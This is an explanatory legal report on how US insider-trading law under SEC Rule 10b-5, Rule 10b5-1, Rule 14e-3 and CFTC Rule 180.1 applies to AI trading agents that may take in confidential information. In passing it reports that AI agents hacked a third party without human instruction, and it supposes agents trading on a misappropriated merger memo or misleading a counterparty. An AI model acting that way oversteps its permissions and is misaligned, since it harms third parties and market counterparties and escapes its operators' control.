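# Insider-trading compliance for AI trading agents in securities, futures and event contracts

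## AI trading agents, non-public information and the two US regulators

Illegal insider trading in the US means buying or selling a financial instrument on the basis of confidential information, in breach of a duty not to use it that way. Until recently, the trader was always a person or a program following rules that a person had written. Now software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also chooses and places orders. It can trade company shares, futures, and contracts that pay out on elections or football games. Before trading, it may read its operator's email, documents and data feeds, some of which may be confidential. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) police these markets, and the SEC's rules can treat as fraud a use of information that the CFTC's rules allow.

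### How a trading agent works

Here, a trading agent is software that uses a language model or other learned model to choose and place orders without a person approving each one. The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent to trade for their own account or for clients.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes the basic loop of an AI trading agent. A program gathers prices, indicators and news into a prompt (the text that the model receives). The model returns a list of trades, and the program passes them to a broker or, in a test, to a simulated market. In Wang's test, the agent makes decisions after every fifth daily close. The prompt describes the state of the market, the portfolio's cash and positions, and the recent returns of 56 large US stocks, with at most three headlines per stock from the previous 72 hours. The model returns orders in a fixed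 format, such as "buy this stock up to a given share of the portfolio", and the simulator fills them at the next morning's opening price.

Most published systems add components to that loop. FinMem gives the model a layered memory of past events, and TradingAgents splits the work among several agents that act as analyst, trader and risk manager. Many agents also have tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a document search, a calculator or a broker's order interface. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of more than fifty studies, advises builders to keep research separate from order routing and to log every prompt, retrieval and tool call for audit.

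An older trading algorithm follows rules that a person wrote. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for a day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut. Anyone can read that rule and list its inputs. A confidential email cannot affect its orders, because the code does not refer to email. An AI agent has no comparable list of inputs, because any text in its prompt can change its orders. The same inputs also don't guarantee the same trades. When Wang repeated a run with the same model and changed only the random seed, the two returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points.

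Written instructions can change how an agent trades. In six paired runs, a single prompt rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut one agent's stock holdings by 30.3 percentage points. This is mildly encouraging for compliance by instruction, but following a cash target is much easier than judging whether a sentence in an email is confidential.

Wang reports that thousands of user-funded AI agents already trade live. In June 2026, House Democrats pressed the SEC about agents at retail brokerages, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Professional trading desks are adopting agents more slowly. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) found traders who expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while.

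### Shares, futures, swaps and event contracts

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone who buys 10 shares at $50 and sells them at $56 makes $60. Shares are securities, a legal category that also includes bonds and fund units.

A future commits two parties to a later sale at a price they agree today. If a buyer agrees to take 5,000 bushels of wheat in December at $6.00 a bushel, and wheat costs $6.30 by then, the buyer gains $1,500 and the seller loses $1,500. In a swap, two parties exchange payments that depend on a later rate, price or event. For example, one firm might agree to pay another 4% a year on $1 million and receive a benchmark interest rate on the same amount. If the benchmark averages 5%, the first firm collects a net $10,000 for the year.

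An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. It usually takes the form of a yes-or-no question with a $1 payout, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains, and traders commonly read the price as the market's estimate of the probability. If a contract on whether a named company will announce a merger by 30 June trades at 40 cents, one hundred "Yes" contracts cost $40. If the company announces a merger by then, the buyer receives $100, a profit of $60; otherwise the buyer loses the $40. Ignoring fees, the expected profit per contract is *p* − 0.40 dollars, where *p* is the true probability, so the buyer breaks even on average when *p* is 40%.

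If that buyer has seen the merger papers, *p* rises to 0.95 and the expected profit is 55 cents on an outlay of 40 cents, or about 138%. Using the same information to buy the company's shares would return about 30% if the bid were 30% above the market price. An agent with accounts in both markets therefore has a strong financial reason to prefer the event contract.

### Who oversees what

The SEC oversees securities, and the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over futures and swaps, with two exceptions. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that the SEC regulates security-based swaps, such as a swap on one company's shares, and that the two agencies share jurisdiction over security futures. The statutory definition of a swap includes a payment that depends on whether an event occurs, if the event could have a financial, economic or commercial consequence.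 The CFTC reads that definition as covering event contracts, so a platform that offers them to the general public must register as a designated contract market (DCM), the CFTC's term for an exchange. These exchanges handled more than $25 billion of event-contract trading in 2025, compared with futures worth about $31 trillion in notional value. According to the Congressional Research Service, they listed roughly 1,600 new event contracts that year, up from an average of five a year between 2006 and 2020.

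Prediction markets and state gaming authorities are fighting in court over whether event contracts are swaps at all. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed writing its position into its rules, as reported in Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. It would treat sports event contracts as swaps, but not sportsbook wagers, according to VitalLaw's *CFTC*. The boundary between the SEC's and CFTC's jurisdiction is also unsettled. On 18 June 2026 the two agencies jointly asked for comment on the definitions of "swap" and "security-based swap", according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The definition of a security-based swap matters for the merger contract above because it covers some events at a single company that directly affect its finances, so an operator cannot assume that everything on a prediction market falls under the CFTC's rules.

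Private bodies do much of the daily policing. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a self-regulatory organisation under SEC oversight. It writes conduct rules for brokers, examines and disciplines them, and searches trading records from across the stock exchanges for suspicious patterns. The National Futures Association supervises futures firms in a similar way. Brokers carry customers' orders to the market and must supervise their own staff and systems. Exchanges write rules and monitor trading on their own venues, which a DCM must do as a condition of its registration.

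### What makes a trade insider trading

No federal statute explicitly bans insider trading in securities, as Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, point out. The ban grew out of a general fraud provision, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling any security. Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a July 2026 memorandum from the law firm Skadden, list what the government has to show: a purchase or sale of securities, on the basis of material non-public information, in breach of a duty, with the required state of mind. A decision merely to keep holding a stock is generally not enough. (How closely the information must connect to the trade divides the courts; the SEC's own rule treats awareness of it as sufficient.)

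Material non-public information, or MNPI, is information that is not generally available and that a reasonable investor would consider important to a trade. Analysts may lawfully combine public facts with unimportant non-public ones, a practice known as building a mosaic, and language models are very good at it. The mosaic defence weakens if any one of those facts is both important and non-public.

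A breach of duty separates criminal trading from good research. Traders owe no general duty to everyone else in the market, so a passenger who overhears two strangers discussing a takeover on a train can generally trade on it. A duty of trust and confidence comes from a job, a contract or a relationship. A contract may restrict an operator more than it expects. Michael and colleagues warn that a confidentiality agreement may forbid using deal information for any financial benefit, not just to trade in the company that supplied it.

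Under the classical theory, the duty falls on insiders of the company whose securities are traded. In 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur found a very rich ore deposit in Ontario, and officers and employees who had the drilling results bought its shares before the company announced the find. A federal appeals court held in 1968 that anyone in that position must either disclose the information or abstain from trading. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* traces this rule to a 1961 SEC decision.

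The misappropriation theory covers outsiders, who owe a duty to the source of the information rather than to the company's shareholders. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was considering a tender offer, a public bid for another company's shares. He did no work on the deal but traded on what he learned about it. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that breaching a duty to the source in this way is enough for fraud. Both theories also cover people tipped by someone who breaches a duty by passing the information on.

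A fraud charge requires scienter, meaning intent or recklessness. Courts do not recognise software as having a state of mind, so Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look for scienter in the people around the model. The SEC could ask whether anyone knew that a data source contained MNPI, who set the model's permissions, and whether anyone reviewed its output. If an employee knows, or consciously avoids knowing, that a model can use secrets in breach of a duty, that may establish the required knowledge, and a court may sometimes attribute it to the firm.

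The CFTC has its own fraud rule for futures and swaps, Rule 180.1, which lets many traders trade on non-public information they lawfully have.

### Four routes into the agent

An agent can receive non-public information through its training data, documents it retrieves, memory it shares with other users or agents, messages, or tool outputs.

Training data is the hardest route to inspect. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove observes in *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* that firms often train models on order flow and execution history, and that a model keeps no record of which data points shaped which output. Wang's results show how much market history a model can retain. Given no data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25,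 which is not clearly different from zero. The 2022 prices were public and appear in a great deal of text, so the test does not prove that a model would reproduce one confidential memo. Secrets in a general-purpose model will also often be out of date by the time anyone trades with it. A firm that trains a model on its clients' recent orders is probably a greater concern.

An agent can also obtain non-public information through an ordinary file search. The search returns whatever passages match, so if the index includes a deal team's folder, a routine query about a company can bring back a draft merger agreement. *SEC sues over $2.7 million in alleged insider trades from partner's laptop* (Romero, 2026) describes a human parallel. In a complaint filed in June 2026, the SEC alleges that a retired footballer with no access to deals of his own made about $2.7 million by trading on corporate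 secrets from his partner's work laptop.

With shared memory, one agent can retrieve information that another saved earlier, without its original context. Michael and colleagues describe "cross-deal contamination", which can arise when agents load material from several active matters into one knowledge base. An agent helping bankers with an acquisition might save a note that a company is likely to receive a bid, and a trading agent might retrieve the note a week later with no record of its source. A provenance label, which records a piece of data's source, date and attached duties, helps only if it stays with the information when an agent summarises it.

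Messages and tool outputs most resemble an ordinary tip. For example, a colleague might mention a coming announcement in a chat that the agent monitors, or a vendor's feed might return figures that the licence forbids the operator to trade on. This information tends to be recent, and so is more likely to be material. If the operator keeps the logs of prompts and tool calls that Fu recommends, they will record this information and any retrieved documents, but not what the model learned in training.

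### No decided case so far

Michael and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no reported case had yet addressed insider trading by or through an AI model. That still appears to be true in early December 2026, although confidential investigations would not be visible. Manabat found no insider-trading statute or SEC rule specific to AI as of May 2026. The SEC (2026) announced on 10 November that it had filed 348 enforcement actions in its fiscal year, and that two-thirds of the 235 standalone actions charged at least one individual. The year's prominent insider-trading defendants were people with familiar kinds of access. Federal prosecutors in Boston indicted 30 lawyers and associates over trading on mergers (Hoffman, *The next big insider-trading case won't look anything like this*, 2026). In November, a court barred an employee of a company that prepares SEC filings from further violations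 after he admitted trading on filings before publication (InvestmentNews, *Court bars EDGAR filing agent employee after insider trading guilty plea*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about how well existing law will work for AI agents. Joseph Hall, a law firm partner quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, says the law of liability "rests on the ability to attribute conduct to human actors". He thinks agents that act for long periods without direction conflict directly with it. In September, after OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Michael and colleagues are less worried. Their approach looks sufficient for most foreseeable cases, because somebody usually chose the data sources and set the permissions.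 It is weakest where an agent comes across a secret that nobody at the firm knew it could reach.

Section 15(g) of the Exchange Act and section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act require brokers and investment advisers, respectively, to maintain and enforce policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material non-public information (MNPI). The SEC can bring a case under either provision without proving that anyone traded on MNPI. Michael and colleagues think these provisions may pose a more direct risk to firms than an insider-trading charge.

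## Securities: Rule 10b5-1 and trading by computer program

An insider-trading charge under Rule 10b-5 is harder to bring than a case over weak policies because it requires a trade and considerably more proof. As Manabat explains, the SEC and the courts derived the ban on insider trading from fiduciary duties and duties to disclose. They had human traders in mind, so each element of the charge must be adapted somewhat to apply to an AI agent.

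### The elements, applied to an agent

The purchase or sale is the easiest element to establish. An order an agent places in its operator's account is the operator's order, and the rule's words "directly or indirectly" cover someone who trades through software. If an agent merely drops a planned sale after retrieving a takeover memo, there is generally no trade to charge.

Whether information is material and non-public depends on the information itself. An agent that retrieves a draft merger agreement has retrieved MNPI even if it classifies the agreement as routine.

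Software cannot owe a duty of trust and confidence, so the duty has to belong to the operator, an employee or whoever supplied the information. Rule 10b5-2 lists three situations that create this duty under the misappropriation theory: a person agrees to keep information confidential; two people have a history of sharing confidences, so the recipient should know to keep the information confidential; or the information comes from a spouse, parent, child or sibling. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2000, it described the list as non-exclusive and wanted to close a gap that let relatives exploit family secrets. For most operators, confidentiality agreements matter more than the other two situations. An agent that accepts a data vendor's terms online may create such an agreement on its operator's behalf, since US contract law generally allows automated systems to conclude contracts.

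An accidental leak into an agent's inputs fits the law on tipping poorly. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a tip counts as a breach of duty only if the insider gained something personally by giving it. An employee who shares the wrong folder with a trading agent gains nothing, so the SEC would have to show that the operator owed a duty to the source, for example under a confidentiality agreement with a client.

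The remaining elements are the link between the information and the trade, and the state of mind behind the trade. These are the hard ones to apply to an AI agent.

### Possession, use and awareness

Federal appeals courts have disagreed since the 1990s about what it means to trade "on the basis of" information. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), two convicted traders argued that public information had drawn them to the stocks, so the inside tips they also held had not caused the trades. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, rejected the argument and favoured a test of knowing possession, which requires only that the trader knowingly had the information when trading. Axelrod and Engelmyer treat the test as the court's holding. The Eleventh Circuit later read that part of the opinion as a non-binding aside, because the Second Circuit had also said it did not need to decide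 the point. The Second Circuit removed most of the doubt in 2008, when it adopted the test in *United States v. Royer*.

The Eleventh Circuit chose a stricter test in *SEC v. Adler* (1998). Pegram, one of the defendants, attended a board meeting of the company Comptronix on 14 September 1989 and sold shares that month. He argued that the SEC had to prove he used what he heard there. The court agreed, though it called the question "difficult and close". It reasoned that Section 10(b) is about deception, and that the Supreme Court had repeatedly described insiders who take advantage of information, not insiders who merely have it. The best argument against this test was that the SEC can rarely prove directly whether a trader used the information. The court therefore let possession create a strong inference of use, which the trader can rebut with evidence such as an earlier plan to sell.

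Later in 1998 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, decided a criminal case, *United States v. Smith*, and required prosecutors to prove that the defendant had used the inside information. It rejected the Eleventh Circuit's inference because courts may not presume facts against a criminal defendant.

In 1971 the SEC required MNPI to be a factor in the decision to trade, but in 1978 it dropped that requirement without explaining why. The *Adler* court suggested that the SEC could write a rule if the use test frustrated its enforcement, and the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000. Under Rule 10b5-1(b), a trade is on the basis of MNPI if the person making it was aware of the MNPI at the time.

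The rule has not ended the dispute. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that the Eighth Circuit in 2008 and the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 still required proof of actual use, without relying on the SEC's definition. They also expect courts to defer less to the rule now that the Supreme Court has abandoned, in 2024, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Nelson (2025) wants the Supreme Court to settle the dispute with something close to the *Adler* approach, a presumption of use that the defendant can rebut.

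The choice of legal test matters more for an agent than for a person, because an operator can check by experiment whether a document caused an agent's trade. An operator that has kept the exact model version and the full prompt can rerun the decision a hundred times with the confidential memo and a hundred times without it. If the agent buys in 90 runs with the memo and 30 without, the memo probably mattered. If it buys in about 90 of each, the operator has better evidence of non-use than most human defendants could produce. A single rerun would prove little, given how much Wang's results varied between runs with identical inputs. This evidence could rebut the inference of use in a court that follows *Adler*, but it should make no difference to liability under the awareness standard.

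Axelrod and Engelmyer worry about a cruder use of AI as a defence, in which someone receives a tip, asks an AI system to analyse the stock, and then cites the analysis as the reason for the trade. They think this defence might create reasonable doubt even in a court that applies the knowing possession standard. That seems to overstate the defence slightly, because the chat history would be timestamped, and a request for reasons to buy made minutes after a call from an insider would help the prosecution.

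### When only the model has read the document

Suppose a trading agent retrieves a draft merger agreement from a shared drive and buys the target's shares, but nobody at the firm has opened the file. The firm made the purchase, but whether it was aware of the merger depends on whose knowledge counts as the firm's.

One argument for attribution is that a court may treat the knowledge of the employee who granted access as the firm's. Michael and colleagues list data ingestion, model development, compliance approval and surveillance among the roles where this could happen. Another argument is that if unread documents never counted, a firm could send secrets straight to its agents and tell its staff not to look. Courts already treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as a form of knowledge, partly to prevent this. A firm also generally cannot disown what its human traders know, so it would be odd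 if it could escape that rule by replacing them with software.

The opposing arguments are mainly textual. The rule requires awareness of the information itself, and an administrator who knows that a drive holds deal documents does not know that a particular company is about to receive a bid. A human trader's knowledge can be attributed to a firm because the trader knows something, but the law treats a model as a tool. Michael and colleagues also accept that a firm is not automatically treated as knowing everything its employees know. Rule 10b5-1 defines only "on the basis of" and does not change the rest of insider-trading law, so the SEC must still prove scienter.

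Attribution looks strongest when the same person knew that the drive held papers on pending deals involving listed companies and that the agent could trade those companies' securities. That person lacked only the target's name, and connecting the agent to the drive anyway looks reckless. If the administrator reasonably believed that the search index excluded deal folders, a fraud charge would probably fail for lack of scienter. If a reviewer opens the log after the trade and sees the merger agreement, someone at the firm is then aware of it, and further purchases of the target's securities are much harder to defend.

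### The defence for firms

Under Rule 10b5-1(c)(2), an organisation has a defence to the awareness standard if it proves that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and that it had reasonable policies to keep its decision-makers from breaking insider-trading law. Those policies may restrict trading in affected securities or stop decision-makers from learning the information. An individual who runs an agent for a personal account cannot use this defence.

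The wording assumes that an individual makes each investment decision, but with a trading agent nobody does. A firm could argue that it easily meets the condition because no individual was aware of the information. The SEC could reply that the firm has to identify a decision-maker to prove what that person did not know. A more workable reading treats the portfolio manager who set the agent's strategy and limits as the decision-maker. Even then, the firm has to prove that its policies were reasonable. A barrier that keeps the manager out of the deal team's folders but lets the manager's agent search them would probably fail that test.

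### Plans made in advance

Rule 10b5-1(c)(1) protects a trade that the trader committed to before learning the MNPI. A typical user is an executive who receives shares as pay and wants to sell some each month, whatever happens at the company. eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* contains the rule's full conditions, and the trader has to prove that the trade met them.

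Before becoming aware of the information, the trader must have signed a binding contract to trade, instructed another person to trade, or adopted a written plan. Configuring an agent probably doesn't count as instructing "another person", so an operator would need a written plan that includes the agent.

The plan must then take one of three forms. It can specify the amount, price and date of the trades. It can contain a written formula, algorithm or computer program that determines them. Or it can bar the trader from later influencing how, when or whether to trade, provided that anyone else who has that influence is unaware of the MNPI.

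A program that sells 1,000 shares on the first trading day of each month if the price is above $50 easily fits the rule. A language-model agent is also a computer program, and the rule's text does not require a program to be predictable or easy to read. But the SEC explained in 2000 that the defence exists so that people can carry out plans they made while unaware of inside information. An agent that receives new documents every day makes new decisions, and if one of those documents is a takeover memo, the resulting trade does not follow from the original commitment in any useful sense. An operator has a respectable argument for the defence if the agent is restricted to a fixed list of public data feeds, but a poor one if it searches the operator's inbox.

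A court would probably see an evasion if an operator relied on the no-influence form while an agent with discretion traded on a memo the operator never saw. The form's condition about unaware decision-makers would literally allow this, because it refers to persons and a model is not one. An operator who can edit the prompt, add documents or pause the agent also still has influence over "how, when, or whether" it trades. Removing the ability to stop the agent is not worth the legal defence, because that ability is an important safety control. A better arrangement is to give the stop button to someone who receives no MNPI.

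The trade must also follow the plan. The trader loses the defence by changing the amount, price or timing, or by entering or altering a corresponding or hedging position in the same securities. An operator who runs one agent under a plan to sell a stock and another that buys options to hedge the stock could lose the defence without noticing.

In December 2022 the SEC added several conditions:

- The trader must act in good faith throughout the life of the plan, as well as on the day of adopting it. An operator who steers the agent by choosing which documents reach it would fail.
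- Directors and officers must wait until the later of 90 days after adoption and two business days after the company reports its results for that quarter, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other traders must wait 30 days. The company itself has no waiting period.
- Directors and officers who adopt a written plan must certify in it that they are unaware of MNPI about the company and are acting in good faith.
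- A trader other than the company can generally have only one such plan at a time for a company's securities, and can rely on only one single-trade plan in any 12 months. There are exceptions for some consecutive plans and for sales to cover tax on share awards. Contracts with several brokers can count as one plan, but a change to any of them is then a change to the whole.

Retraining an agent's model can start a new waiting period, because any change to the amount, price or timing of the trades ends the plan and starts a new one. Guidance on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, applies this to a change in an algorithm or computer program that affects any of the three. If an employee who is not an officer adopts a plan on 1 March, the agent can begin trading at the end of March. If the employee then retrains the model on 15 April, trading has to stop until the middle of May,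 and the employee must be unaware of MNPI on the day of retraining. If the employee retrained the model every four weeks, the waiting period would never end.

Smaller changes can have the same effect. Editing a prompt can change the amount of a trade, as Wang's rule about holding cash did. A provider that hosts the model may replace it with a newer version, and Rule 10b5-1's definition of a modification does not depend on who makes the change. An operator who wants the defence should therefore keep the model version, the prompt and the list of inputs unchanged for the whole plan. It's less clear how to treat an agent that saves notes from past trades and acts differently as they accumulate. The operator could argue that the program included this memory from the start, and the SEC could argue that the program that traded in June was not the one in the plan.

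The plan defence can help a corporate insider with a simple selling program, but it is almost useless for an agent that trades actively. Most operators will therefore have to rely on keeping material nonpublic information (MNPI) away from the agent.

### Tender offers

Rule 14e-3 is stricter. Once someone has taken a substantial step towards a tender offer, anyone else who possesses material information about the offer may not trade the target's securities, including options on them, if they know or have reason to know that the information is non-public and that it came from the bidder, the target or someone acting for either. The SEC does not have to prove a breach of duty. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in the O'Hagan case, at least for trading like O'Hagan's.

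The train passenger who overhears two strangers discussing a takeover can therefore be liable for trading if the takeover is a tender offer and the strangers are evidently the bidder's bankers. An agent that picks up a draft offer from a misdirected email puts its operator in a similar position. The rule's wording also suits unread documents better than the awareness standard does, because a firm can possess a file that no employee has opened, and "reason to know" is easier to prove than actual knowledge. The SEC would still have to show what the firm had reason to know, though a folder with the bidder's name on it might be enough. The rule's defence for organisations is much like Rule 10b5-1(c)(2) and raises the same difficulty over who made the decision.

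The rule does not cover a merger completed by shareholder vote without a tender offer, or trading in the shares of another company that the news might affect.

### Shadow trading and SEC v. Panuwat

"Shadow trading" means using confidential information about one company to trade the securities of another whose price is likely to respond. The leading case concerns Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, who learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer and bought short-term call options in Incyte, another mid-sized drug company. Mondaq's *The SEC Wins Shadow Insider Trading Trial* reports that he placed the trade seven minutes after learning of the deal. The options gave him the right to buy Incyte shares at a fixed price and would pay off only if the share price rose soon. When the deal became public a few days later, Medivation rose by 20% and Incyte by 8%. The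 Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* reports that his options doubled in value, for a profit of more than $100,000.

Panuwat argued that he had no confidential information about Incyte because none of his information came from Incyte. The district court disagreed because Medivation and Incyte belonged to a small niche of the industry, so news that a buyer would pay a premium for Medivation was material to Incyte. The law firm Proskauer describes three grounds on which the jury could find that Panuwat breached a duty to Medivation: the company's insider-trading policy, the confidentiality agreement he had signed, and an employee's general duty when entrusted with confidential information. The jury deliberated for a little over two hours and found him liable on 5 April 2024, after an eight-day trial summarised in the SEC's *Jury Returns Verdict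 Finding Defendant Matthew Panuwat Liable for Insider Trading* (2024).

In September 2024 the judge upheld the verdict. He fined Panuwat three times the profits and permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company (Baker and Erroll, 2024, *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*). The SEC did not have to show that Medivation had expressly banned trades in Incyte. The jury could infer intent from the confidentiality of the information, the timing of Panuwat's purchase and the fact that he told nobody about it.

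Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 11 June 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. Much depends on a sentence in Medivation's policy that banned employees from using inside information to trade the securities of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. Panuwat says the list is complete and does not include Incyte, while the SEC says it only gives examples. According to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), Judge VanDyke called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while Judge Nguyen thought the policy's drafters had chosen broad language deliberately. The jury did not say which of the three duties it relied on, so Judge VanDyke suggested that the case would need a new trial if any of them was legally wrong. Akin Gump thinks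 a new trial is the most that Panuwat is likely to win.

The Regulatory Review cites J.W. Verret and Gregory Lawrence, who argue that the theory discourages insiders from trading anywhere in their own industry and so makes prices less informative. Kayla Kershen objects that liability would depend on how each employer worded its policy. Grewal (2024), then the SEC's enforcement director, said there was "nothing novel" about the case. The present SEC still defended the verdict in June 2026, although Michael and colleagues mention a view that the agency has become less interested in new theories of this kind. Relying on any such loss of interest would be risky for an operator, because if the court affirms, the theory will have its first endorsement from a federal appeals court and a later commission could use it freely.

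An agent could shadow trade without anyone intending it. If an agent is barred from trading Medivation but can retrieve the Pfizer memo and is asked to maximise returns in drug stocks, it could easily buy Incyte, because language models are good at identifying similar companies. A restricted list that names only the company in the memo would not stop the order. The agent's speed would also reveal little about what its operator intended, though it would suggest that the memo caused the trade. Seven minutes was damning for Panuwat because people rarely buy short-dated options that fast without a reason, but an agent may act within minutes of every document it receives.

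### The mosaic theory

The mosaic theory draws support from *Dirks*, in which the Supreme Court called it "commonplace" for analysts to seek out information, often by questioning corporate insiders. Michael and colleagues list card spending, app usage and satellite images among the data that agents now combine. An agent may use such data if no piece is both material and non-public, and if no contract or duty makes trading on it improper. The agent's conclusion may be extremely valuable and known to nobody else, but that does not make it MNPI, because the operator produced it by analysis.

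The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether information about an uncertain event is material depends on the event's probability and size. Suppose a takeover would lift a company's shares by 30%, and a non-public calendar entry raises the estimated chance of one from 5% to 25%. The entry raises the expected value of the shares by about 6% (0.20 × 30%), which a reasonable investor would almost certainly want to know. An entry that raises the chance from 5% to 6% adds only 0.3% and is probably immaterial. Courts have no numerical cut-off, so this rough calculation is mainly useful for sorting obvious cases.

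Under the awareness standard, one piece of MNPI defeats the mosaic defence. An operator who knows about the first calendar entry is aware of MNPI when the agent buys, even if a hundred satellite images also support the trade. In a court that requires use of the information, the operator could still argue that the images alone were enough. Such arguments have a poor record. Axelrod and Engelmyer list Raj Rajaratnam, Rajat Gupta and Doug Whitman among the well-known defendants who tried a mosaic defence and lost.

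Agents also raise the harder question of whether many immaterial facts can be material together. A search might return twenty non-public calendar entries from one client, each of which raises the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. Each entry is probably immaterial alone, but together they move the expected value by the same 6%. The mosaic theory, as usually stated, tests each piece separately, which favours the operator. The SEC could answer that the client's calendar is one body of confidential information, and that the operator took all of it from the same source under the same duty. That seems the better argument, particularly if the operator set up the search. A human analyst would seldom collect enough immaterial facts from one source to raise this question, but an agent with access to a client's calendar could collect them in a single query.

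## Futures and swaps: CFTC Rule 180.1

A company that learns something important about its own business usually can't trade its own shares until the information is public. It can generally trade futures on that information immediately, because futures markets developed around traders who know their own business better than anyone else does.

A farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels of wheat might sell ten futures contracts of 5,000 bushels each to fix the price in advance. The size of that order depends on non-public information about the farm. If the farmer had to publish the harvest estimate first, the price could move before the order reached the market, and the hedge would be worth less. Airlines, mines and refineries are in the same position. Trades like these also add private knowledge of supply and demand to futures prices, which is a large part of what makes those prices useful.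 A wheat future has no issuing company, so there are no shareholders to whom an insider could owe a duty.

Commodities law already punished some misuse of information before 2010. Section 4b of the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that governs futures and swaps, bans traders from defrauding the people they trade for. In 1997 the CFTC applied it to a vice president at a meat processor who had used his knowledge of his employer's large orders to trade for his own benefit. The agency cites that case in *In the Matter of Jon P. Ruggles*. Manipulation was much harder to prove, because the CFTC had to show that an artificial price existed and that the accused had the ability to influence prices, caused the artificial price, and specifically intended to create it.

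### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, added by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a swap, a future or a sale of a commodity in interstate commerce. Congress took the quoted words almost unchanged from section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. The CFTC modelled Rule 180.1, in force since 15 August 2011, on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It said in the adopting release, *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), that it would be "guided, but not controlled" by court decisions on Rule 10b-5.

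Rule 180.1, reproduced in FindLaw's *Prohibition on the employment, or attempted employment, of manipulative and deceptive devices*, prohibits anyone from "intentionally or recklessly" using a scheme to defraud, making a misleading statement of a material fact, or engaging in a practice that operates as a fraud. It also prohibits false reports about crops or market conditions.

In some ways Rule 180.1 is broader than its model, SEC Rule 10b-5. It covers attempts, and the CFTC need not prove any effect on the price. Section 6(c)(1) also does not require a purchase or sale. If a pre-trade gate rejects an agent's order for futures, the CFTC could still allege an attempt, provided it can show that a person acted intentionally or recklessly, whereas a rejected order for shares leaves no trade to charge as insider trading. The CFTC also applies the rule to deception in connection with the "pendency,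 or termination" of a swap, so an agent that ends a swap early because of misappropriated information could also expose its operator to liability.

Commenters on the draft rule disagreed about insider trading. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, asked the CFTC not to adopt the misappropriation theory, and a committee of the American Bar Association wanted the ban on insider trading kept out of the rule. An association of West Virginia fuel dealers wanted a ban on trading on inside information. The CFTC took a middle position, recognising that derivatives traders had long used material non-public information that they obtained lawfully and allowing them to continue. But a person may violate the rule by trading on such information in breach of a pre-existing duty, or after obtaining it through fraud or deception. The duty may come from "another law or rule, or agreement,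 understanding, or some other source".

Having the information is therefore not enough for a fraud charge, as Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*. An operator has to ask where the information came from and what the operator promised in return for it.

### Silence and misleading statements

Under paragraph (b), Rule 180.1 does not require a trader "to disclose to another person nonpublic information that may be material" to the price of a transaction, unless a statement the trader makes to that person would otherwise be misleading in an important way. Congress put nearly the same limit in section 6(c)(1), so the CFTC could not remove it by changing the rule.

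The CFTC explained that silence is deceptive only if the trader already had a duty to speak, whether the trade takes place on an anonymous exchange or in private negotiation. It treats "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence, but a half-truth can be fraud.

This difference matters for an agent that negotiates. On an exchange, an agent submits only a price and a quantity. Swaps and block trades (large, privately arranged futures trades) often begin with a conversation, and a language model tends to answer the questions it receives. If a counterparty asks whether anything is wrong at the operator's plant, the agent can lawfully decline to comment. If it replies that the plant is running normally when its own records show a shutdown, it has made a misleading written statement on the operator's behalf. An operator should probably give such an agent a fixed refusal for questions about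 the operator's own business instead of letting it compose an answer.

### Recklessness and what a firm knows

The CFTC requires at least recklessness, which it defines as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is "very difficult to believe the actor was not aware" of what they were doing. Carelessness and honest mistakes do not meet this standard.

Rule 180.1 has no counterpart to the SEC's awareness standard. The CFTC refers to trading "on the basis of" non-public information, but the rule does not define the phrase, so a defendant can argue that the agency must prove the defendant actually used the information. Rerunning an agent's decision with and without a document may therefore be more useful evidence in a futures case than in a securities case.

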